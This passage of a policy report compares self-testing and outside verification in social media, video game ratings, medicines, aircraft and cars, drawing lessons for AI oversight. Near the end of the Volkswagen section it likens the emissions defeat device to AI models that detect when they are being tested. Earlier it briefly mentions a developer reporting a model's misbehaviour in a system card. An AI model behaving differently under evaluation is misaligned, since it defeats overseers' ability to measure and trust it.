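Some outsiders gathered their own data. In September 2020, researchers at New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook already ran a public library of political advertisements, but the library left out most information about who advertisers had targeted.

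Within weeks, Facebook told the researchers to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the personal accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the team, which also cut off their access to the advertisement library and other research tools. The company argued that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and pointed to the privacy program it ran under a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers answered that these people were all advertisers, whose names were already public. Two days later Samuel Levine, an official at the commission, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

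Facebook had good reason to worry about academics taking data from its platform. An academic's personality quiz had supplied the data that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used for political advertising around the 2016 election. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that a judge imposed that penalty in October over the company's false assurances about privacy, in a lawsuit that followed the scandal. Meta expects to win on appeal. But the quiz had taken data from users' friends without their knowledge, whereas the Ad Observatory's volunteers chose to share the advertisements shown on their own screens. Privacy was a serious concern but a weak objection to the Ad Observatory, and no outside body could overrule the company.

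The research that Facebook interrupted was checking how well the company enforced its political ad policy. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads to measure how well Facebook detected political ads that advertisers hadn't declared. It estimated that Facebook missed 61% more of these ads than it caught. In the United States, 55% of the ads Facebook flagged were not political.

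CrowdTangle, a tool for following how public posts spread, lasted longer. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let journalists and researchers use it. From 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, used it to post a daily list of the ten American link posts that drew the most reactions, comments and shares. Conservative commentators often dominated the list. Facebook replied, correctly, that reactions were a poor guide to what most people saw, but CrowdTangle had no figures for views, so its users couldn't check how large the difference was. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in early 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. More than a hundred organisations and researchers had asked it to wait until January 2025.

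The replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some ways, such as including comments and view counts. But most newsrooms can't use it, and Meta's terms for its research tools allow only research that the company authorises "in its sole discretion". Meta has also begun to share Instagram data with a few research institutions, through a program that the Center for Open Science describes for participants. The data comes from teenagers who agreed to share it and whose parents also agreed. Researchers can learn a good deal this way, but they can't count on keeping access, because a company that grants it voluntarily can also end it.

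### Data that turned out to be wrong

Researchers who do get data from a company have to trust that it is complete. In 2018, the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One with Facebook, which was meant to be a careful response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2020 it gave approved academics figures on about 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with random noise added so that nobody could identify individuals.

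In the summer of 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy found that these figures didn't match a report on popular content that Facebook had just published. In September the company admitted that the American data left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. It apologised and blamed a technical error.

Suppose misleading sites account for 6% of the links politically engaged users see and 2% of the links everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size, the true average is 4%, but a researcher with the faulty data would have reported 6%. An error like this can make Facebook look worse than it is, which is one reason to believe it was accidental. But academics had worked with the data for more than a year, and Giglietto caught the mistake only because a second set of figures happened to exist.

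The joint project on the 2020 election, which produced the later deactivation study, had stronger protections. The outside academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the last word on what the papers said, but only Meta's staff could work with the raw data. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that switched a random group of users from the usual algorithm-ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months, the switch had not measurably changed their political attitudes. On Facebook, users with the newest-first feed saw about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the project's first papers added to research showing little evidence that key features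 of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

However, Meta had changed its algorithm during the experiment, introducing dozens of emergency measures around the election against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced untrustworthy sources' share of news views by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation as well as that version did.

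Guess and colleagues replied that they had measured the feed as it operated at the time, and had warned in the original paper that the results might differ in other circumstances. Meta had also announced several of the measures in 2020, so it did not hide them all. A rough calculation suggests that the criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content without reversing it. If the measures cut such content in the algorithmic feed by 24% for the whole three months, and did not affect the other feed, the gap under the ordinary algorithm would have been a little over a quarter instead of two-thirds. Nobody can correct the finding about attitudes in the same way, because the experiment was not run with the ordinary algorithm.

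Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched the project from the start as an unpaid observer. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research trustworthy but advised against using the arrangement as a model. Meta's employees knew what data the company had and how its systems worked, while the academics often didn't know enough to ask for what they needed.

### What changed when the law required access

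The European Union's Digital Services Act took some of these decisions away from the companies. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow each recommendation or why it won't. The companies must publish the reports but can remove confidential material.

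Until the first audit reports came out in late 2024, the public had no duty-by-duty account of where auditors thought large platforms fell short. The reports are much less useful for understanding harm. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to children, but doesn't define a good assessment. Auditors often had to start from the platform's own interpretation of its duties, and some declined to give an opinion on matters the Commission was already investigating. Such an audit can confirm that a company has a process for studying the effects on teenagers without revealing what those effects are.

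Article 40 lets researchers ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who reacted to them. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, which checks their independence, security and reasons for needing the data. If it approves the application, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create a serious security or confidentiality problem, but the regulator decides whether to make them.

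The Commission has used these powers against several companies. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. Meta disagreed and said its tools met the law's requirements. TikTok said it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams and warned that the demands could conflict with European privacy law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The process for requesting internal data was barely a year old in December 2026, which is less time than a serious study of teenagers' mental health takes.

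### The comparison with AI

Campaigners for children's safety draw on this history. The consumer group Common Sense Media launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. Its head of AI, Bruce Reed (2026), explained why in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* He wrote that young people had been "the crash-test dummies for social media" for two decades, and urged governments and parents to verify instead of trusting. Dixon (2026), who tests products for the institute, complains in *What we’ve learned from three years of testing AI* that every AI company sets its own safety standard.

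The comparison is strongest for the effects of AI on its users. Only the developer can see millions of people's conversations with a chatbot, just as only Meta could see everyone's feeds. If a company finds in those conversations that heavy use makes lonely teenagers lonelier, it will have to decide whether to publish the finding, as Meta had to with Mercury.

The comparison with social media is weaker for tests of what a model can do. Nobody outside Meta could rerun the Facebook feed, but anyone with an account can question a released chatbot, and a university can repeat a published benchmark without permission. AI developers also publish more than social media companies did. Anthropic reported some of Mythos 5's misbehaviour in its system card, while Facebook's slides on body image became public only through a leak. Governments are also involved much earlier. Reed already counts a dozen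 national AI safety institutes, though they focus on national security and not on children.

AI products change so often, and behave so differently from one setting to another, that they resist standardised testing, as Hendrix (2026) pointed out when he interviewed Reed in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Reed agreed that this was a big technical challenge. A single change of algorithm caused the election researchers the same difficulty. AI is harder to study in this respect because a chatbot may go through several versions before a study of its users is finished.

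Developers may also conclude from Meta's experience that it is safer not to study their own products' effects. Zuckerberg argued in October 2021 that attacking companies for doing such research would teach them this lesson. His argument was self-serving, but it has become stronger because lawyers have since used Meta's internal research against the company at trial. If an AI company decides not to run its own version of Mercury for this reason, outside researchers with a legal right to the data could still run one.

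## How well did the video game industry rate its own games?

Supporters of self-regulation can point to a better record in video games than in social media. American game companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 under threat of a federal rating system, and parents and shops still use its ratings. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) praised the board for having "the strongest self-regulatory code" in entertainment, a remark the ESRB repeats in its timeline. Outsiders can also check the board's work, because anyone can buy a game, play it and compare it with its label.

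### From Sega's council to an industry board

In May 1993 the console maker Sega announced a Videogame Rating Council to rate the games for its own machines. Sega appointed the members, who were experts in education, psychology and sociology. They rated each game as suitable for general audiences, for players 13 and over, or for players 17 and over. Sega was about to release Mortal Kombat, a fighting game with gory finishing moves. Sega's version showed no blood unless players entered a well-known code, and the council rated it for players 13 and over.

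Journalists and consumer groups found the council's ratings vague and inconsistent. Nintendo, Sega's main competitor, refused to use them.

Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games in December 1993 and March 1994. Hours before the first hearing, the industry announced that it would develop a common rating system, and in February Lieberman threatened to propose a federal commission if it didn't. The companies formed a trade association that spring. Nintendo still objected to Sega's system, so the association founded the ESRB, which began work in September. Sega's rating council closed the same year.

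The ESRB still belongs to the trade association and is funded by publishers' fees, so it isn't independent of the industry. But no publisher decides the ratings of its own games. An AI developer that tests its own model and writes its own system card is closer to Sega's council than to the ESRB.

### How the ESRB rates a game

An ESRB rating combines an age category with content descriptors, such as "Blood" or "Use of Drugs", so that parents know what to expect. The categories include E for everyone, T for players aged 13 and over, M for 17 and over, and AO for adults only.

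For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a long questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other content, and sends a video of typical play that includes the most extreme scenes. ESRB's *Ratings Process* also requires publishers to disclose relevant content that players can't normally reach.

Two managers described the next steps in *Part 6* (Harris, 2020) of an oral history on the ESRB's website. Staff check the video against the questionnaire, and at least three raters watch it. Publishers never learn the raters' names. Each rater writes down a provisional rating before talking to the others, which makes it harder to go along with the group. After a discussion they rate the game again, and one of them presents the result to senior staff. The senior staff compare it with past ratings of similar games and can overrule the raters, though the managers said this happens very rarely.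 The publisher then accepts the rating or changes the game and starts again.

These are sensible precautions against pressure from publishers and colleagues, but they don't help if the publisher leaves something out, because the raters do not play the game. ESRB staff usually play boxed games for four or five hours, but only after release.

The board had practical reasons for working this way. Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*, an older account of the process, describes six raters who could handle 150 games a month before the holidays. With three raters per game, each would have watched about 75 videos a month, or three or four every working day. They could not have played that many games to the end, since some take more than 100 hours.

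No rater sees a download-only game before release. The developer answers an online questionnaire, and software calculates the rating. When the ESRB introduced such a system for console downloads in 2011, it told Digital Trends that it would test each game within 24 to 48 hours of release. It now uses a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group it runs with rating boards in other countries. Google's app store adopted the IARC system in 2015.

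### Content the raters never saw

In 2005 players found a sexually explicit scene in Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas, a crime game with an M rating. The developer, Rockstar, had cut the scene over concerns about the rating but left it in the game's code, where ordinary players couldn't reach it. A modification for the PC version, nicknamed "Hot Coffee", unlocked it. Rockstar at first blamed the people who wrote such modifications, but players then unlocked the same scene on consoles with a cheat device. The ESRB changed the rating to AO, which most shops refuse to stock, and restored the M when Rockstar released a version without the scene.

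In May 2006 the ESRB moved another game, The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion, from T to M, partly because it contained more detailed gore than the raters had considered. The next month the board tightened its rules on hidden content and announced fines of up to $1 million for publishers that failed to disclose it.

Senator Sam Brownback introduced the Truth in Video Game Rating Act in September 2006. It would have required the ESRB to play the full game instead of relying on the publisher's video. Neither the bill nor a second version in 2007 made it out of committee.

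Brownback's bill might have helped with a game like Oblivion, but it would probably have missed Hot Coffee. A rater could have played San Andreas from beginning to end without reaching the scene. Raters would have learned of it only if someone searched the code or Rockstar disclosed it. For a similar reason, AI evaluators ask for versions of a model that don't refuse requests.

### Shops and the age limits

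An M rating has little effect if a 14-year-old can buy the game anyway, so the FTC sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games. In 2000, 85% succeeded. By 2005 the figure had fallen to 42%, though regional and local shops still sold to 63% of the children who tried. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reports that in 2008, children succeeded in 20% of attempts across 253 stores.

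In the spring of 2012 the FTC found that 13% of children who tried to buy an M-rated game succeeded, compared with 24% for a ticket to an R-rated film, 30% for an R-rated DVD and 47% for a CD with a warning about explicit content. This was a real achievement for the game industry, and federal law did not require shops to turn children away. Shops were still doing so after the Supreme Court removed much of the legal threat in 2011 by striking down California's ban on selling violent games to minors.

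The figures are also evidence that outside measurement helps. A government agency designed the test, repeated it for more than a decade and published results for the large chains. The Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' trade body, admits in its *FTC Survey* that its members had been doing badly, and calls the agency's first survey a "wake-up call" that led them to revisit their policies and reinforce staff training. The surveys alone can't explain the improvement, because music shops went through the same tests and did much worse. Game publishers and the ESRB also worked toward it, and the ESRB sends out its own mystery shoppers twice a year.

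### How accurate were the labels?

The FTC's shoppers tested whether shops respected the ratings, but not whether the labels described the games correctly. To examine that, Haninger and Thompson listed all 396 T-rated titles available on the major American consoles by April 2001, drew a random sample of 81, and played each for at least an hour. They reported the results in *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (2004).

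The labels for violence were accurate, matching what the researchers saw in 77 of the 81 games. Labels for less central content were much less reliable. The researchers saw blood in 34 games, of which 22 had a matching label, and alcohol, tobacco or other drugs in 12, of which only one did. In 39 games (48%), they saw content that could have justified a label the game didn't have. Thompson's group later studied a random quarter of the 147 M-rated games for the consoles of the time, and the Harvard Gazette (2006) reports that 81% had unlabelled content.

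These percentages probably overstate how badly the system misled parents. The ESRB's raters consider context, so they might ignore a bottle in the background that a researcher would count. An unmentioned swear word also matters less on a game already rated M. Neither result shows that a game belonged in a different age category.

On the other hand, a player can miss a lot in an hour, so there may have been more unlabelled content than the researchers found. In seven of the T-rated games, the label listed something they didn't come across. A publisher knows where its most extreme scenes are, and its own video can show things that an outsider with limited time would miss.

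None of this depends on the disputed question of whether violent games make children more aggressive, because a label can describe harmless content accurately or leave out something harmful.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is an item that players buy with real money without knowing what is inside. In April 2020, the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced a warning label for games that sell them. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, compared the two boards' decisions on 66 games that both had rated. The boards disagreed on 40 (61%), mostly because the ESRB had not labelled games from before the announcement, while PEGI had encouraged publishers to label them. After Xiao removed those older games and the other cases with a reasonable explanation, the boards still disagreed on 5 of the remaining 31 (16%).

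One of the five was Genshin Impact, among the highest-grossing games in the world, in which players pay for a chance to get new characters. The publisher had not properly disclosed this to the ESRB, and the loot box label was missing for more than two years. The ESRB told Xiao that its testing after release had concentrated on content that could affect the age category or the descriptors. The label affected neither. The ESRB corrected the mistake after Xiao raised it.

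Xiao also checked 100 games on Google's app store that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. The label there depends on the developer's answers to the IARC questionnaire. Xiao played the 71 games that had no label and found loot boxes in every one. IARC replied that the label had reached Google's store only in February 2022 and that games rated earlier didn't need it, but accepted that three games should have had one. However, parents can't tell an exempt game from a game without loot boxes, and all 29 labelled games were also from before February 2022.

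Comparing the 16% with the 71% is not a fair test of whether human raters are far more accurate than a questionnaire, because only the 16% leaves out older games. Xiao's first method also can't detect a game that both boards missed. Human review probably catches more than a questionnaire, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much more.

In a follow-up, *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (2023), Xiao found correct labels on 89% of games with loot boxes in Microsoft's store, 70% in Sony's, 54% in Nintendo's and 7% in Epic's. Penalties for nondisclosure have been small. PEGI can fine a publisher up to €500,000, but it fined Activision Blizzard and Plaion €5,000 each, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Activision Blizzard, Plaion fined for not disclosing loot boxes*.

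The British government asked the industry to regulate loot boxes itself before it would consider a law. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games before and after the new rules took effect in July 2024. Only 23.5% of the games with loot boxes disclosed them, and none required a parent's consent before a child could buy one. The researchers sent their evidence to Apple and the trade body that wrote the rules, but months later all the games that had been breaking the rules were still doing so.

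South Korean law has required companies to publish the odds of each loot box reward since March 2024. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) found that 84% of the top iPhone games with loot boxes did so. In Britain only 8.6% consistently gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found, though that is a stricter measure. Before the law, a South Korean industry body had regularly reported compliance above 90%. But published odds can be false. In January 2024 the country's consumer regulator fined the publisher Nexon about $8.9 million after establishing from the company's internal documents that it had deliberately given players wrong odds years earlier.

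Researchers have repeatedly linked spending on loot boxes to problem gambling, but Xiao and Park note that the evidence on whether one causes the other is less clear. PEGI has nonetheless required new games with loot boxes to carry a rating of at least 16 since June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PEGI Updates EU Video Game Age-Rating System* (2026). The ESRB said in March that it had no plans to do the same, because the change might confuse parents.

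### Would the same system work for AI?

The ESRB's labels were most reliable for violence, which is easy to see. Haninger and Thompson could check a label with a console and an hour of play. Some faults in AI models are just as visible, such as insulting users, but the most dangerous abilities aren't. Finding them can take teams of specialists, as in Anthropic's exercise on engineered crop disease. In this respect AI is more like aircraft and medicines, whose worst dangers customers can't see either.

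Console makers and shops also enforced the ratings. The major console makers don't license unrated or AO games, and most shops refuse AO games too, so a publisher that ignored the ESRB would lose most of its customers. When the ESRB gave an early version of The Punisher an AO for its violence, the developer turned the worst scenes black and white and got an M. AI developers sell directly to the public through their own websites and apps, so nobody is in a similar position to refuse an unrated model. App stores could refuse one, but Google owns one of the largest and is also a frontier developer.

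The board has a conflict of interest in using this power, because an AO rating can ruin a game commercially and the board belongs to the companies that would lose the money. Critics have long accused it of being too lenient with the Grand Theft Auto series for this reason. *GTA 6 Age Rating* (Beresford, 2026) reports that the ESRB rated the latest game M and PEGI rated it 18. The ESRB has rarely given an AO for violence alone, but outsiders can't easily tell whether this is because it is lenient or because publishers tone down their games to avoid one.

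The ESRB can also correct its mistakes after a game is released. If a parent finds unexpected gore, they can take the game away, and the board can change the label. An AI developer that underestimates how much its model helps people make a biological weapon may not be able to correct the mistake in time.

AI developers could face the same threat of legislation that produced the ESRB nine months after the first Senate hearing. But legislators who accept a voluntary system need a way to find out whether it works. For games, much of the evidence came from the FTC's teenage shoppers and from academics who played the games themselves.

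## What happened when makers tested their own aircraft, cars and medicines?

A medicine or an aircraft can have a fatal fault buyers can't see. Governments now review both before they go on sale, and set safety and emissions standards for cars, but the makers still do most of the testing. Reforms, often passed after people had died, mainly changed who else sees the results and who can repeat the tests.

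### A medicine tested for its flavour

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

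Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. Massengill had also learned that the liquid was toxic, but in its first telegrams it asked for the bottles back without mentioning that the liquid could kill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. Those six gallons poisoned 105 people, according to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

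Selling an untested drug was legal at the time. The FDA could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, and they didn't. The company's owner denied responsibility, saying there had been "no error in the manufacture of the product". He was right in the narrow sense that the factory had made the mixture it meant to make.

A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress then passed a law that also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Under both laws, the company runs or pays for the trials and the FDA judges the results.

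### When a drug's maker pays for the trial

The best-known comparison of company-funded medical trials with others is a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored research was 1.27 times as likely as other research to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 in every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

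The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Part of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak rival, or give the rival at a poorly chosen dose, and such a trial would still pass the checks if it were well run.

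Mixed funding may reduce the gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those funded by industry and others. Both figures are very high, but the most cited trials are not typical, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial if the treatment worked.

Animal research shows a different pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal tests of statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies that companies had not funded. A plausible reason is that a company uses animal tests to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, so it loses money if the results are too optimistic. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies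 drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the other 28.

Antidepressant trials provide the clearest evidence of what an outside reviewer adds. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Only 51 of the trials had been published, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive in the journals. Most of the unfavourable trials had never been published, and articles on several others presented them as successes. Doctors who relied on journals therefore saw only some of the company-run trials that the FDA had reviewed.

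### What Boeing's staff knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and added software called MCAS to correct their effect on the plane's handling. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

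The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the design but relied partly on Boeing employees it had authorised to check the plane on its behalf. American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* dates this kind of delegation at Boeing to 1956, when the FAA's predecessor was short of resources.

Boeing saw warning signs in its own tests of the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. No rule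 required Boeing to tell the agency about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four did.

In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan. Two years later, a representative asked whether a single failed sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness.

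Boeing's staff had therefore found or suspected the main problems years before the crashes. Better internal testing might have added little, because the company already had the information that the FAA lacked.

A survey Boeing carried out in November 2016 helps explain why. More than 520 people in its delegated unit took part. Of the FAA's representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report such pressure. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't establish that pressure changed any particular decision. It was honest self-assessment by Boeing, but the committee got it from a whistleblower after the planes had crashed.

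### Did Boeing certify 96% of its own work?

An unnamed FAA official said that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work, according to a New York Times article that the Bend Bulletin reprinted as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*. Critics often say that Boeing certified 96% of the MAX itself, but the official was describing the company's work in general, and the FAA had already approved the MAX in 2017.

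The official figures for the MAX are lower and rose over time. According to an inspector general's report cited by the House committee, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The report also estimates that four American manufacturers together approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, so the official's 96% is plausible for Boeing's work that year.

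Both percentages count a minor task the same as a vital one. The tasks delegated by 2016 included the plans that covered MCAS, Fierce Electronics reported in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. But the FAA was still involved. The agency said in its defence that its staff had put in 110,000 hours and flown or supported 297 test flights, according to The New York Times' *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (2019).

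The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, an expert panel appointed by the transport secretary, sided with the FAA on several points. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) found that the agency had kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for itself until late in the process. The committee judged the whole system effective and warned against dismantling delegation. It cited, among other evidence, a fall in deaths on US airlines from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

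Comparing 1996 with 2019 overstates the improvement, because several large crashes made 1996 an unusually deadly year and the 2019 figure excludes the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Still, flying became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated more and more work, so delegation can't be as reckless as the MAX case alone would suggest.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegated unit's structure didn't give its staff enough independence. These findings are compatible with the panel's, since an agency can follow the process and still approve a plane it doesn't fully understand.

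The FAA also made mistakes. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power, and hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the change. In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

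### What the FAA took back, and what it returned

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the crashes, and it became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The agency also can't delegate approval of a critical system until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react, which for MCAS would have included the assumed four-second reaction time.

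The law also set up an expert panel on delegation. The *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, and the FAA (2024) accepted them all. The agency had already stopped delegating the most sensitive work. HSToday reports that FAA staff made the compliance decisions on the redesigned MAX themselves before it returned to service in November 2020. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and human factors.

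Boeing has regained the simpler job of confirming that each newly built MAX and 787 matches its approved design. The FAA took over this work for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, the FAA handed it back in July 2026 after an eight-month review in which Boeing's checks and the FAA's own inspections gave comparable results. Comparing results like this is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a company's tests, though it works best when both sides check against an agreed design.

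### Crash tests that the makers didn't design

American car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government buys some of the cars to check. In the 1990s, outsiders began running harder tests than the law required. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, started rating cars in 1995 by crashing part of the car's front into a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments and motoring and consumer groups, published its first results in February 1997.

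Euro NCAP tested seven small cars and gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting its occupants. Manufacturers objected that the tests were too severe and that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 earned four that July. Sales of the Rover 100 fell, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year.

The makers' objection had some merit. Euro NCAP ran its frontal test at 64 kilometres per hour, while the coming European legal test used 56, and a car designed for one kind of crash can do worse in another. But Volvo met the standard quickly, which suggests that the companies had underestimated what was possible or had seen little reason to try.

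In 2012 the American institute added a test in which a car hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. Eight of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models got one of the two lowest ratings. Mercedes, whose C-Class did badly, argued that such crashes were rare and unusually severe. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, but some strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested. The institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

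The ratings reflect real crashes to some extent. The institute estimates that drivers of cars rated good in the 1995 test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Some of that difference may come from other features of the cars or their drivers, but insurers pay for crashes, so they have a financial reason to want tests that predict them.

Even this independent programme uses manufacturers' own crash data for some ratings, though the institute repeats a sample of the tests itself. A manufacturer that cheated would risk an embarrassing result when the institute tested a car it had bought at a dealership.

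### Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat official emissions tests. The software detected a test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions almost by accident. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed in a California government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed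 within the limit.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

An outside laboratory that repeated the standard test would have got the same misleading results as one that Volkswagen owned. The engineers found the discrepancy because they measured the cars' emissions under conditions that the software didn't detect as a test. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval of new cars. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty with models that can detect when they are being tested.

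### Kettles, toys and the CE mark

The EU lets makers approve many products themselves. A company that wants to sell an electric kettle there can assess its safety without using an outside laboratory, keep a file of the evidence, sign a declaration that the kettle meets the law and print the letters "CE" on it. National authorities can demand the file, test kettles from the shops and order a recall, and someone hurt by a defective kettle can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless.

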